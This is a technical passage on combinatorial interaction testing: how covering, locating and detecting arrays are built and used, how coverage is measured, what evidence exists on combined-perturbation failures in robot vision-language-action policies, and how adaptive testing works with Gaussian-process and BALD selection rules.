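Testing every combination of levels soon takes too many runs. Seven factors with five levels each have 78,125 configurations. A covering array of strength t is a much shorter list of configurations in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. An array of strength 2, also called a pairwise array, contains every pair of levels from any two factors, and an array of strength 3 contains every triple from any three.

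The smallest pairwise array for four yes/no factors has five rows (0 means no and 1 means yes):

| Row | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has four pairs of levels (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 pairs. Reading columns a and b together gives 00, 01, 10, 11 and 11, which includes all four pairs, and the other five choices of columns also include all four. Five runs therefore test every pair, while testing every combination of all four factors takes 16.

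Four rows cannot cover all 24 pairs. Each row contains six pairs, so no pair could appear twice, and the four rows would form an orthogonal array. But the smallest orthogonal array for four yes/no factors has eight rows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) points out in a tutorial that covering arrays always exist, while an orthogonal array of a given kind may not.

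A pairwise array leaves out many larger combinations. A policy that fails only when a is yes and both b and c are no would pass all five runs above. Testers usually settle for strength 2 or 3 because most of the software failures researchers have analysed involve only a few factors.

### How array size grows

For yes/no factors, *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the exact size of the smallest pairwise array. With N rows, the largest possible number of factors is the number of ways to choose N/2 (rounded up) items from N − 1.

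| Rows | Most yes/no factors | All combinations of that many factors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 35 | 34 billion |
| 10 | 126 | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

We can build such an array by putting a 0 at the top of every column and exactly ⌈N/2⌉ ones below it, with all the columns different. The top row gives every two columns the combination 00. Because the two columns have equally many ones but differ, each has a 1 in some row where the other has a 0, which gives 10 and 01. They also share a 1 in some row, which gives 11, because together they have more ones than there are rows below the top. With N = 5, this produces the array above.

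A rougher argument works for any strength. Suppose each of k factors has v levels and the tester fills N rows at random. One row contains a given combination of t levels with probability 1/v^t, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. There are C(k, t) · v^t such combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors. The expected number of missing combinations is below 1, which means that some array with none missing must exist, as soon as

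N > v^t · ln(C(k, t) · v^t)

The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling it adds a roughly fixed number of rows. Raising the strength by one multiplies the size by v or more. The bound is loose. For ten yes/no factors and strength 2, it gives 21 rows, although six are enough.

### A pairwise array for the refund agent

The levels of the refund agent's six factors (4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2) make 134 pairs and 528 triples. Request type and deadline position alone have 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and a row can hold only one of them, so a pairwise array needs at least 12 rows. By the same reasoning, a three-way array needs at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rows. Either array may need more rows to fit in the combinations of the other factors.

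For pairs, 12 rows turn out to be enough:

| Row | Request | Deadline | Record | Tools | Manner | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | damaged | before | complete | normal | vague | English |
| 2 | damaged | last day | date missing | time-out | pushy | Spanish |
| 3 | damaged | after | conflicting | out of date | polite | English |
| 4 | unwanted | before | complete | time-out | polite | Spanish |
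| 5 | unwanted | last day | date missing | out of date | vague | English |
| 6 | unwanted | after | conflicting | normal | pushy | Spanish |
| 7 | wrong item | before | date missing | out of date | pushy | English |
| 8 | wrong item | last day | conflicting | normal | polite | Spanish |
| 9 | wrong item | after | complete | time-out | vague | Spanish |
| 10 | not shipped | before | conflicting | time-out | vague | English |
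| 11 | not shipped | last day | complete | out of date | pushy | Spanish |
| 12 | not shipped | after | date missing | normal | polite | Spanish |

These rows also contain 233 of the 528 triples, or 44%. The lower bound rises to 108 rows for strength 4 and 324 for strength 5. Strength 6 requires all 648 configurations.

### Building arrays with IPOG, ACTS and PICT

Testers normally leave the construction to software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, explain how to use NIST's free tools. The best known of these, ACTS, uses an algorithm named IPOG, which *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) describes. IPOG adds one factor at a time:

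1. List all combinations of the first t factors.
2. Add a column for the next factor. In each existing row, choose the level that covers the most new combinations (horizontal growth).
3. If combinations are still missing, add rows that contain them (vertical growth).
4. Repeat from step 2 until every factor has a column.

For the four yes/no factors and strength 2, the first step gives 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding c gives 000, 011, 101 and 110, which already contain every pair, so there is no vertical growth. Adding d gives 0000, 0111, 1011 and 1100, with a tie in the third row that the algorithm can break either way. The rows still lack c = 0 with d = 1 and c = 1 with d = 0. No row can contain both pairs, so the algorithm adds two rows and ends with six.

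That is one more than necessary because the algorithm makes the best choice at each step and never revises an earlier one. If its fourth row had been 1101, which covers fewer new pairs, a fifth row of 1110 would have covered all three remaining pairs.

Other versions of IPOG take longer to run but produce smaller arrays. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) found that IPOG-F produced smaller arrays than IPOG on average, but needed more than an hour for three programs that IPOG finished in under two minutes. The extra time is usually worthwhile when testing a learned policy, because each row removed from the array saves at least one run.

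Impossible combinations complicate the construction. If the shop counted its 30 days from delivery, an unshipped order could only be before the last day, and rows 11 and 12 would be impossible. Deleting them would leave a gap, because row 11 is the only row that combines a complete record with out-of-date data, so the tool has to apply the constraint while it builds the array.

In ACTS, the tester writes constraints as logical rules. The algorithm removes impossible combinations from the list it has to cover, which here leaves 132 pairs. Whenever it sets a factor's level, it checks that the row can still be completed without breaking a constraint. It can skip this check for factors that don't appear in any constraint.

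Microsoft's free tool PICT instead builds the array one whole row at a time, also by greedy choices, according to SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, a software vendor's help page. PICT converts the tester's if-then rules into a list of forbidden combinations, which it keeps out of every row.

Neither tool guarantees the smallest array. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) uses integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to look for a valid pairwise array with a fixed number of rows. The search starts at the best size for the same problem without constraints. If it finds a valid array, it keeps trying one row fewer until no valid array exists. Otherwise, it adds rows until it finds one.

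### Finding the responsible combination

When a row fails, the passing rows help to identify the cause. Suppose that only row 0111 of the five-row array fails and that the policy always gives the same result on the same configuration. No single level can be responsible, because each level in the failing row also appears in a passing row. The row's six pairs divide as follows:

| Pair in the failing row | Passing row that also contains it |
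|---|---|
| b = 1, c = 1 | 1110 |
| b = 1, d = 1 | 1101 |
| c = 1, d = 1 | 1011 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | none |
| a = 0, c = 1 | none |
| a = 0, d = 1 | none |

The tester can check the three remaining pairs separately with three more runs: 0100, 0010 and 0001. Each run contains one of these pairs, and all its other pairs have already appeared in passing runs. If 0100 fails, then a = 0 with b = 1 is enough to cause the failure. If all three runs pass, the failure depends on at least three factors.

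Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe this as subtracting the set of combinations in passing tests from the set in failing tests. They warn that the remaining set can be large. If only row 7 of the refund array fails, nine of that row's 15 pairs remain possible causes.

A locating array lets the tester skip the follow-up runs. Colbourn and McClary introduced these arrays, in which no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of rows, so if one combination is at fault, the pattern of failing rows identifies it. The five-row array lacks this property because the three suspect combinations all appear only in row 2. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) gives a seven-row locating array for one faulty pair among four yes/no factors, which is two rows more than the covering array.

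A detecting array meets a stricter condition, which is that every harmless combination appears in at least one row with no faulty combination, and therefore in at least one passing row. The tester can then find the faulty combinations by listing those that appear only in failing rows. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) notes that this can be quicker than identifying them from a locating array. For both kinds of array, the tester must choose in advance the maximum number of faulty combinations to allow for. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (2019) allows for at most one, on the grounds that testers usually care about this case.

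Constraints can make two combinations impossible to tell apart by testing. Under the delivery rule, every unshipped order is before the deadline. If the agent fails whenever the customer is vague and the order is before the deadline, it also fails whenever the customer is vague and the order has not shipped, so no test can show that the second combination is harmless. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) calls this masking and adapts the definition of a detecting array so that the array does not have to separate such combinations.

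### When failures are random

All these methods assume that a faulty combination fails every time. Suppose instead that a pair makes the policy fail 30% of the time and that the policy otherwise always succeeds. If the pair appears in r rows and the tester runs each row m times, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^(r · m)

If a pair appears in only one row and fails 30% of the time, the chance of seeing it fail is 30% with one run of that row and 83% with five. In the refund array, 98 of the 134 pairs appear in only one row. Catching any given one of them with at least 95% probability takes nine runs per row, or 108 in total. If the pair failed only 10% of the time, it would take 29 runs per row, or 348 in total.

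The tester can also spread the repeats over different rows. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* studies arrays in which every combination appears in at least λ rows. For the refund agent, λ = 5 requires at least 60 rows, the same number of runs as five repeats of the 12-row array. The chance of catching the pair is the same, but the different rows cover more triples and leave fewer combinations that could explain a failure. They also help if the failure depends on a third factor, because five repeats of a single row might never include the level that triggers it.

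Random results also make the cause harder to find, because a passing run no longer rules out a combination. In the five-row array, the pair b = 1, c = 1 appears in rows 0111 and 1110. If this pair fails 30% of the time, there is a 9% chance that both rows fail and a 42% chance that only one does. If only one fails, the tester would rule out the pair that caused the failure and suspect three harmless pairs.

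Occasional failures can also lead testers to blame a combination that didn't cause them. A policy that fails 5% of the time regardless of the combination has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60 runs.

For such cases, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker suggest treating a combination as suspect if its ratio of failing to passing tests exceeds a threshold, T. A pair that fails 30% of the time has a ratio of about 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a pair that fails 5% of the time, so T = 0.2 would separate them if there were many runs. With five runs, one unlucky failure already gives a ratio of 0.25, so it makes sense to run the suspect combinations again.

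### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Testers can measure how much an existing test set leaves out by calculating its t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of t levels that appear in at least one test. This requires no new runs, only the factor table and each test's levels.

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, use the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 as an example. These contain 19 of the 24 pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 79%. The breakdown by factor is more useful than the total:

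| Factors | Missing pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 11 | 75% |
| a and c | 11 | 75% |
| a and d | 10 | 75% |
| b and c | 01, 10 | 50% |
| b and d | none | 100% |
| c and d | none | 100% |

In all four tests, b and c have the same level. If the policy failed, the tester could not tell which of the two was responsible. The tester can add a few tests in which b and c have different levels instead of starting again with a new array.

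Changing one factor at a time from a normal configuration, as Fei and colleagues did for most of *LIBERO-Plus*, leaves many combinations untested. With v levels per factor, it covers a share (1 + t(v − 1)) / v^t of the combinations of any t factors. For pairs of yes/no factors that is 75%, however many factors there are. For the refund agent, changing one factor at a time takes 13 tests and covers 75 of the 134 pairs (56%), while the 12-row array covers them all. The pairs missed by changing one factor at a time all combine two unusual levels, such as a time-out with a missing purchase date.

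Changing one factor at a time makes failures easy to explain, because only one thing differs from the normal case. It also found as many faults as a pairwise tool, with fewer tests, in a study of five programs with 128 planted faults that Kuhn and Dominguez Mendoza's paper cites.

A large test set can still have gaps. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, examined 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables, without combinations in mind. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists the results next to those for other conventional test sets:

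| Software | Pairs | Triples | Four-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% |
| Data analytics, six test sets | 12–65% | 1–39% | not given |

The spacecraft variables have at most six levels each, so the lower bound is only 36 rows for a pairwise array and 576 for a four-way array. The engineers ran far more tests than that and still missed 6% of the pairs and a third of the four-way combinations.

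Kuhn, Kacker and Lei write that testers can be confident the software works for the combinations that appear in passing tests. That claim is too strong even for ordinary software, because a pair of values that passed in one test may fail when a third factor changes. A single pass is even weaker evidence for a learned policy. Coverage also gives every combination equal weight, however often it occurs.

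### Coverage of machine-learning data

Researchers have applied the same measure to the data that train and test machine-learning models. Critics objected that most of the possible combinations never occur naturally, so a low score means little. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) gives the formula:

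SDCC(B, A) = (number of combinations in B but not in A) / (number of combinations in B)

SDCC stands for set difference combinatorial coverage. If A is the training data and B is the deployment data, a value of 0 means every combination in B also occurs in A, and 1 means none does.

*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) describes a model that has to recognise aircraft in satellite images, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. The combinations of image features in each set help explain this. With 12 features, each divided into three ranges, 12% of the pairs of feature values in the smaller set were missing from the larger one, while only 2% of the pairs in the larger set were missing from the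 smaller one.

The measure therefore indicated the right direction of transfer, while the number of images did not. But this is a single comparison between two data sets, and images from two regions can differ in many ways that 12 features do not capture. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* suggests finding the missing combinations and collecting more training examples of them. A tester can similarly use a policy's logs to list the combinations that occur in use but not in the test set.

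A tester can calculate coverage without access to the model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) recommends coverage for cases where the people who supply the data have no rights to the model. The result depends on the tester's choice of features and how the tester divides them into levels.

### Coverage and fault detection

A high coverage score is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, checked this on eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel. They generated hundreds of thousands of random test sets with 2 to 50 tests each and compared each set's score on various measures with the share of known faults it found. Five of the programs had artificial faults, and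 three had real ones from bug reports.

Three-way coverage predicted fault detection well, with an average R² of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. Qin and colleagues say strength 3 worked best because pairwise coverage soon reaches 100% and can no longer separate good test sets from better ones, while at strength 4 and above there are so many combinations that every small test set scores low. Discrepancy, which measures how evenly samples fill the space, also predicted faults fairly well on the smaller programs, but calculating it took longer than the 24-hour limit on the three largest.

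R² varied widely around the average. For random test sets, it was 0.95 in one version of the text-search program grep and 0.04 in one version of the compression program gzip. Part of the correlation may come from the size of the test sets, because a set of 50 tests usually covers more combinations and finds more faults than a set of two. A fairer test of the measure would compare sets of equal size.

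Qin and colleagues rank plain t-way coverage above a weighted mix of several strengths, but their data are inconclusive. The mix had a slightly higher average R², at 0.60. The mix's results for their second measure of correlation repeat its R² values, apparently by mistake. None of the eight programs is a learned policy. In the three with real faults, a test that contained a faulty combination always counted as finding the fault.

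## Evidence on whether learned policies fail on combinations

A covering array of strength 2 or 3 is useful if most failures need only two or three particular factor levels. This appears to be true of ordinary software, based on failure records. There is much less evidence about learned policies, because few researchers have tested the same changes both alone and together.

### Failure records from ordinary software

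Researchers at NIST took reported software failures and counted how many variables needed particular values to trigger each one. Kuhn and colleagues give a two-variable example, a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. A pairwise array that includes both values would catch it.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in a large distributed database at NASA. Related studies covered a web browser, a server, network security software and 15 years of medical-device recalls. All of these failures arose naturally, but another study used errors planted in an aircraft collision-avoidance program.

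The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that two variables were enough to trigger 70% to 95% of software failures, and that practically no failure needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same limit of six, based on thousands of failure reports. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that three-way tests found roughly 90% of the bugs in each of four studies. Three-way testing of ten yes/no factors needs only 13 runs.

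If no failure depends on more than n variables, testing every combination of values for each set of n variables is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues limit this to cases where the variables have only a few discrete values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Robot policies usually meet neither condition, because positions are continuous and each movement changes the robot's next observation.

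Another reason to doubt that the NIST figures carry over is that a neural network has no hand-written conditions. In an ordinary program, a failure like the altitude one can come from a single condition, such as `altitude_adj == 0 && volume < 2.2`, and programmers rarely write conditions on many variables at once. A neural network computes each action from the whole camera image and the instruction, so nothing in its construction limits a failure to two or three factors.

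### Six changes, alone and together

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, checked whether a robot policy's results under single changes predict its results when the changes occur together. They ran six vision-language-action policies, with between 0.68 million and 7.5 billion parameters, on the 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. They used ten starting states per task, 400 in all, and gave each one a fixed set of six changes:

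- the camera's position and angle
- the lighting
- the arm's starting pose
- image quality, such as blur and pixel noise
- the motors' response, such as bias and delay
- the wording of the instruction

Each policy ran seven times from each starting state, once with each change alone and once with all six together, at the same values. The team repeated this at three severities. They doubled the size of the changes from one level to the next, except that they reworded the instructions more heavily. That made 8,400 runs per policy.

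Because the runs are matched, the results can be compared for each starting state. In an emergent failure, the policy passes all six single-change runs but fails the combined run. In a compensated success, the policy fails at least one single-change run but passes the combined run. For example, a shifted starting pose could make the arm stop short of an object, and a bias in the motors could carry it the rest of the way.

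The reported percentages give these counts for one policy, VLA-JEPA, at mild severity:

| | Passed the combined run | Failed the combined run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single-change runs | 313 | 39 |
| Failed at least one of them | 35 | 13 |

Emergent failures make up 39 of the 52 combined failures (75%). Testing only single changes would have given no warning of them. Yet the overall pass rates look reassuring because they are so close. The policy passed all six single-change runs from 88% of the starting states and the combined run from 87%.

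The totals are so close because emergent failures and compensated successes nearly cancel. The same happened with other policies:

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Outcomes changed | Net difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.00 to +6.51) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50% | 12.50% | 29.00% | −4.00 (−10.00 to +2.25) |
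| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.50% | −7.00 (−13.50 to −0.50) |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.50% | −11.00 (−19.50 to −2.75) |

The net difference is the share of starting states that pass the combined run minus the share that pass all six single-change runs. For OpenVLA-OFT, 109 of the 400 outcomes changed, but the two totals differ by only one starting state.

The changes did not always cancel. In 10 of the 18 pairings of policy and severity, the 95% interval for the net difference excluded zero. The sixth policy, PredVLA, provides little evidence about combinations, because rewording the instruction alone brought its success rate close to zero and the other changes could barely lower it further. It passed at most 1.2% of combined runs at any severity.

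### How much luck could explain

Three of the policies, including VLA-JEPA and π0.5, choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole test for these three with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The net difference was less stable. For π0.5 at middle severity, it went from −7 to −3 points.

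Stable rates do not rule out luck, however. If the outcomes were partly random, each repetition would produce about the same number of emergent failures, but from different starting states. A better check would count how many of VLA-JEPA's 39 emergent failures happen again from the same starting states.

VLA-JEPA passed all six single-change runs from 88% of the starting states, so about 88% of its combined-run failures would be emergent if the single-change results were unrelated to the combined result. The actual share was 75%, so the single-change results had some predictive value. The policy failed the combined run from 11% of the starting states where it had passed every single-change run, and from 27% of the others.

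OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA choose actions deterministically, so their changed outcomes are harder to attribute to chance. But some of these starting states may lie near a boundary where the policy's behaviour changes, so one changed outcome doesn't show that the combination causes failures throughout a region.

### Why averages can still add up

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Andrew Liao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with a real robot arm. They trained one type of policy on three tasks and ran it 2,331 times with different object positions, table heights and camera viewpoints. They scored each run by how much of the task the robot completed, for example from 0 to 6 for putting a block in a pot. The effects of the factors on the average score were roughly additive. For example, an unfamiliar camera viewpoint and an unfamiliar table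 height together changed the average by about the sum of their separate effects.

Both findings can be true, because an average doesn't record which starting states fail. Suppose a policy normally succeeds from all of 100 starting states, and a tester makes two changes, A and B:

| Change | Starting states that fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% |
| A alone | 1 to 10 | 90% |
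| B alone | 11 to 20 | 90% |
| A and B | 21 to 40 | 80% |

The two drops of 10 points add up to the combined drop of 20. But states 1 to 20 are compensated successes and states 21 to 40 are emergent failures, so 40 of the 100 outcomes changed.

The type of score matters too. Suppose each change makes the gripper miss its target by 1 cm in the same direction, and the grasp works if the error is below 1.5 cm. The errors simply add up to 2 cm, yet the robot succeeds with either change alone and fails with both. A score for partial progress may fall gradually in such a case, while a pass-or-fail score goes straight from pass to fail.

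Even for average scores, additivity did not hold everywhere. In an experiment limited to the left half of the table, the block-and-pot policy had these average scores:

| | Camera at the back | Camera on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Table raised by 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| Table raised by 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |

The policy scored 4.06 points with the high table and back camera, 3.43 when only the table was lowered, and 3.83 when only the camera was moved to the right. With both changes, it scored 1.00, although it would have scored 3.20 if the effects were additive. The training data had included both heights and both viewpoints. Tests that change one factor at a time from the high table and back camera would miss this combination.

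### Pairs of changes

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six changes from *LIBERO-Plus* and with each of the 15 possible pairs. If the changes acted independently, the success rate for each pair would be expected to equal the product of the two single rates. All 15 pairs had lower success rates than this, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. The researchers concluded that a policy's robustness to combinations cannot be worked out from its robustness to single changes.

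That conclusion depends partly on the choice of yardstick. An additive prediction instead starts from the policy's normal success rate, 97.1% in the same paper's main experiment, and subtracts both drops. By that measure, eight pairs did better than predicted and seven did worse. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Pair of changes | Product | Additive | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 49% | 46% | 38% |
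| Background and sensor noise | 61% | 60% | 51% |
| Object layout and light | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| Camera and robot's starting position | 22% | −1% | 19% |

For the camera and starting position, the additive prediction is a success rate below zero, so any result would beat it. The seven pairs that did worse than both predictions are better evidence of an interaction. A new background lowered success by about 11 points on its own, but by about 20 points when the camera had also moved. These are all averages, so they can't show how many individual outcomes changed.

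### Larger combinations

Xiao and colleagues tested 12 policies with two, four and eight changes at once. The policies' average scores were 16.5, 8.5 and 2.9, on a scale where 100 is normal performance. They say performance fell as the number of categories of change (visual, spatial and control) increased, but the number of individual changes increased at the same time.

The low scores don't show that the changes interact, because the team deliberately picked settings and combinations that had severely reduced the performance of two of the policies. In the earlier single-change tests, one setting of the arm's starting position had done this on its own. To isolate the effect of combining changes, the team would have to run all 12 policies with each change alone, at the same setting used in the combination.

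They also retrained π0.5 on successful runs made under combined changes, which raised its score under the four-change combination by 31.8 points. Training on single changes from *LIBERO-Plus* raised it by 10.9 points, even though that data contained more successful runs. Training on combinations may well help, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because two of the four changes, motor noise and the size of the target object, are not factors in *LIBERO-Plus*.

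### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

If the effects of changes combine in a regular way, a tester could predict the results of larger combinations instead of running them. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this on four vision systems and one language model. Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five severities, give 216 configurations. They ran the 91 configurations with at most two changes, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the results, and used it to predict the success rates for the 125 with all three.

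The overall error was below 7%, and the method used 60% to 80% less computation. Training on configurations with few changes gave better predictions than training on the same number of random configurations. For these systems, tests of one and two changes provided most of the information about average performance under three or four.

The predictions were less accurate under severe changes. Where all three changes were at severity 3 or higher, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. A random forest is poorly suited to this region because it averages results from its training data. If three changes together lower the success rate more than any pair in that data, the forest will predict too high a success rate.

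It is also unclear whether the method would work for policies. Arif and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and an object detector, which give one answer per input, while a policy's small errors can build up over a run. They also had up to 12,630 inputs for checking each configuration, whereas someone testing a real robot may manage only a few runs per configuration.

### Consequences for covering arrays

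Compensated successes weaken the assumption in covering arrays that a harmful combination also causes failures when it appears with other changes. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed at least one single-change run from 48 starting states but passed the combined run from 35 of them. A tester who ran only the combined configuration would have missed most of these weaknesses.

A row of a covering array can pass for the same reason, even when it contains a level that causes failures in otherwise normal conditions. It therefore makes sense to run the single-change tests as well as the array. For the refund agent, the 12-row pairwise array and the 13 single-change tests need at most 25 runs in total, before any repeats.

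### An experiment to measure interaction order

None of these studies shows how many factors a typical policy failure needs. Sawada and Kasahara point out that they cannot tell from their combined run which of the six changes caused a failure. An emergent failure might need all six changes, or it might come from any of the 56 smaller combinations (15 pairs, 20 triples, 15 sets of four and 6 sets of five).

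Most of the evidence also comes from simulated tabletop tasks. The real-robot study by Liao and colleagues varied only three factors and used one type of policy. None of the studies tested a language-model agent, so it is unknown whether, say, a tool time-out and a missing purchase date cause more failures together than separately.

Running the missing 56 combinations would answer the main question for a simulated robot. For OpenVLA-OFT at middle severity, this would take 400 × 56 = 22,400 runs, a little over a third of the 62,400 runs in the original study. The experiment could work as follows:

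1. Choose severities at which each change alone causes some failures but leaves most runs successful. Otherwise one change can hide the effects of the rest, as the reworded instructions did for PredVLA.
2. From each starting state, run the policy with every combination of changes, from none to all six. Use the same values each time and fix the random seeds for image and motor noise.
3. For each starting state, list the minimal failing combinations. These are the combinations that cause a failure although the policy succeeds with every smaller part of them, including no changes at all.
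4. Try each minimal failing combination from several nearby starting states. If the policy usually succeeds there, the original failure was probably a borderline case.
5. Count how many of the remaining combinations contain one change, two changes, and so on up to six.

The result would be a table like NIST's for ordinary software. The tester should also count how often adding a change turns a failure back into a success, since this determines how often a covering array would miss a harmful combination. The tester could then use the recorded runs to test the arrays directly, by comparing the failures in the rows of a pairwise or three-way array with those in the same number of randomly chosen rows.

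If a policy acts partly at random, each combination needs repeated runs, and it counts as a failure only if its failure rate is above a chosen limit. Testing all 64 combinations from 40 starting states, with 20 repeats each, would take 51,200 runs. A smaller test could be done on a real robot. Four changes give 16 combinations, and testing them from 20 starting states with 10 repeats each would take 3,200 runs, or about 53 hours at one minute per run.

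## Adaptive testing: choosing the next run from earlier results

A tester can write out a covering array or a Sobol sample before the first run. Adaptive testing instead uses the results so far to choose each new run, as bisection does along a single line. With several factors, the usual loop is:

1. Run the policy on a spread of configurations, drawn at random or from a space-filling sample.
2. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the result for every configuration not yet tried.
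3. Score the untried configurations by a stated rule, called an acquisition function, and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Run the policy there, add the result to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The rule in step 3 largely determines what the tests produce. Choosing runs with uncertain outcomes produces a map of where the policy does well and badly, while choosing runs that are likely to fail produces a collection of failures. The share of runs that fail in the second case is not the policy's failure rate.

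### Predicting untried configurations

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model built on the assumption that similar configurations give similar results. A formula called a kernel defines how similar two configurations x and x′ are. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−Σ (x_i − x′_i)² / ℓ_i²)

Here σ² is the overall variance of the scores. The length scale ℓ_i is roughly how far factor i can change before an earlier result stops being informative. The model estimates both from the data, and a short length scale indicates that the factor strongly affects performance.

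After some runs with scores y, measured from the overall average, the predicted mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) holds the similarity of x to each earlier run, the matrix K holds the similarities among the earlier runs, I is the identity matrix, and σ_n² is the variance between repeated runs of one configuration. The mean is a weighted sum of the earlier scores. Runs near x count most, and runs close to each other share their weight because they provide largely the same information. The variance is its value with no data minus the reduction due to the earlier runs.

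Suppose a robot has had one run, with the object at 20 cm, and scored 1 point above average. With σ² = 1, σ_n² = 0.1 and a length scale of 10 cm, the formulas give:

| Object position | Predicted score above average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 25 cm | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 30 cm | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 40 cm | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The prediction at 20 cm is slightly below 1 because the model treats part of the good score as random noise. The run has almost no effect on the prediction at 40 cm.

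If the kernel's settings stay fixed, the variance depends only on where the tester has run the policy, not on the scores, so always choosing the point with the highest variance works much like farthest-point selection. The scores affect the choice only when the model re-estimates its length scales.

This model works well with scores for partial progress. For pass-or-fail results, a tester can use a version that predicts probabilities, or a different surrogate such as a random forest or an ensemble of neural networks.

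### Rules that seek uncertainty

The simplest rule picks the configuration with the largest posterior standard deviation, s(x). It often picks extreme corners, where the model is uncertain because it has few neighbours to learn from. A related rule, negative integrated posterior variance, picks the run that would most reduce the variance averaged over all configurations, so it favours runs that help to predict many others.

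With a Gaussian process, both rules target only uncertainty that more runs can reduce, because s²(x) leaves out the randomness of a new run. Some other surrogates predict a variance that includes this randomness, so the same rules can waste runs on configurations where the uncertainty comes only from the policy's erratic behavior. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) avoids this by comparing several plausible versions of the surrogate, such as separately trained neural networks. It uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a result is (a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit). The BALD score is the entropy of the versions' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

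Two configurations can have the same average predicted success probability of 50% but different BALD scores. If every version of the surrogate predicts 50%, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the versions predict 10% and half predict 90%, each version's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. BALD picks the second configuration because a run there would help show which versions are right.

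Expected predictive information gain scores a run by how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the result at another configuration, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. If the tester uses the operational distribution, this score favours runs that improve predictions for common inputs.

### Replaying 2,331 robot runs

Liao and colleagues compared such rules using the real-robot runs they used for their additivity result. For each of the three tasks, they had run a fine-tuned version of π0, a vision-language-action model, once on every valid combination of object position, table height and camera viewpoint. The tasks had 804, 804 and 723 valid combinations, and each run took about a minute.

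With the full map known, the team replayed the selection offline. Each method was given 100 results per task, and the active methods drew their first 30 at random. The team then measured how well the surrogate predicted the scores of all configurations. Active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer runs than random testing to match random testing's lowest error. On a measure that also accounts for the accuracy of uncertainty estimates, it typically needed 50 to 65 fewer. BALD with a group of four neural networks did best overall.

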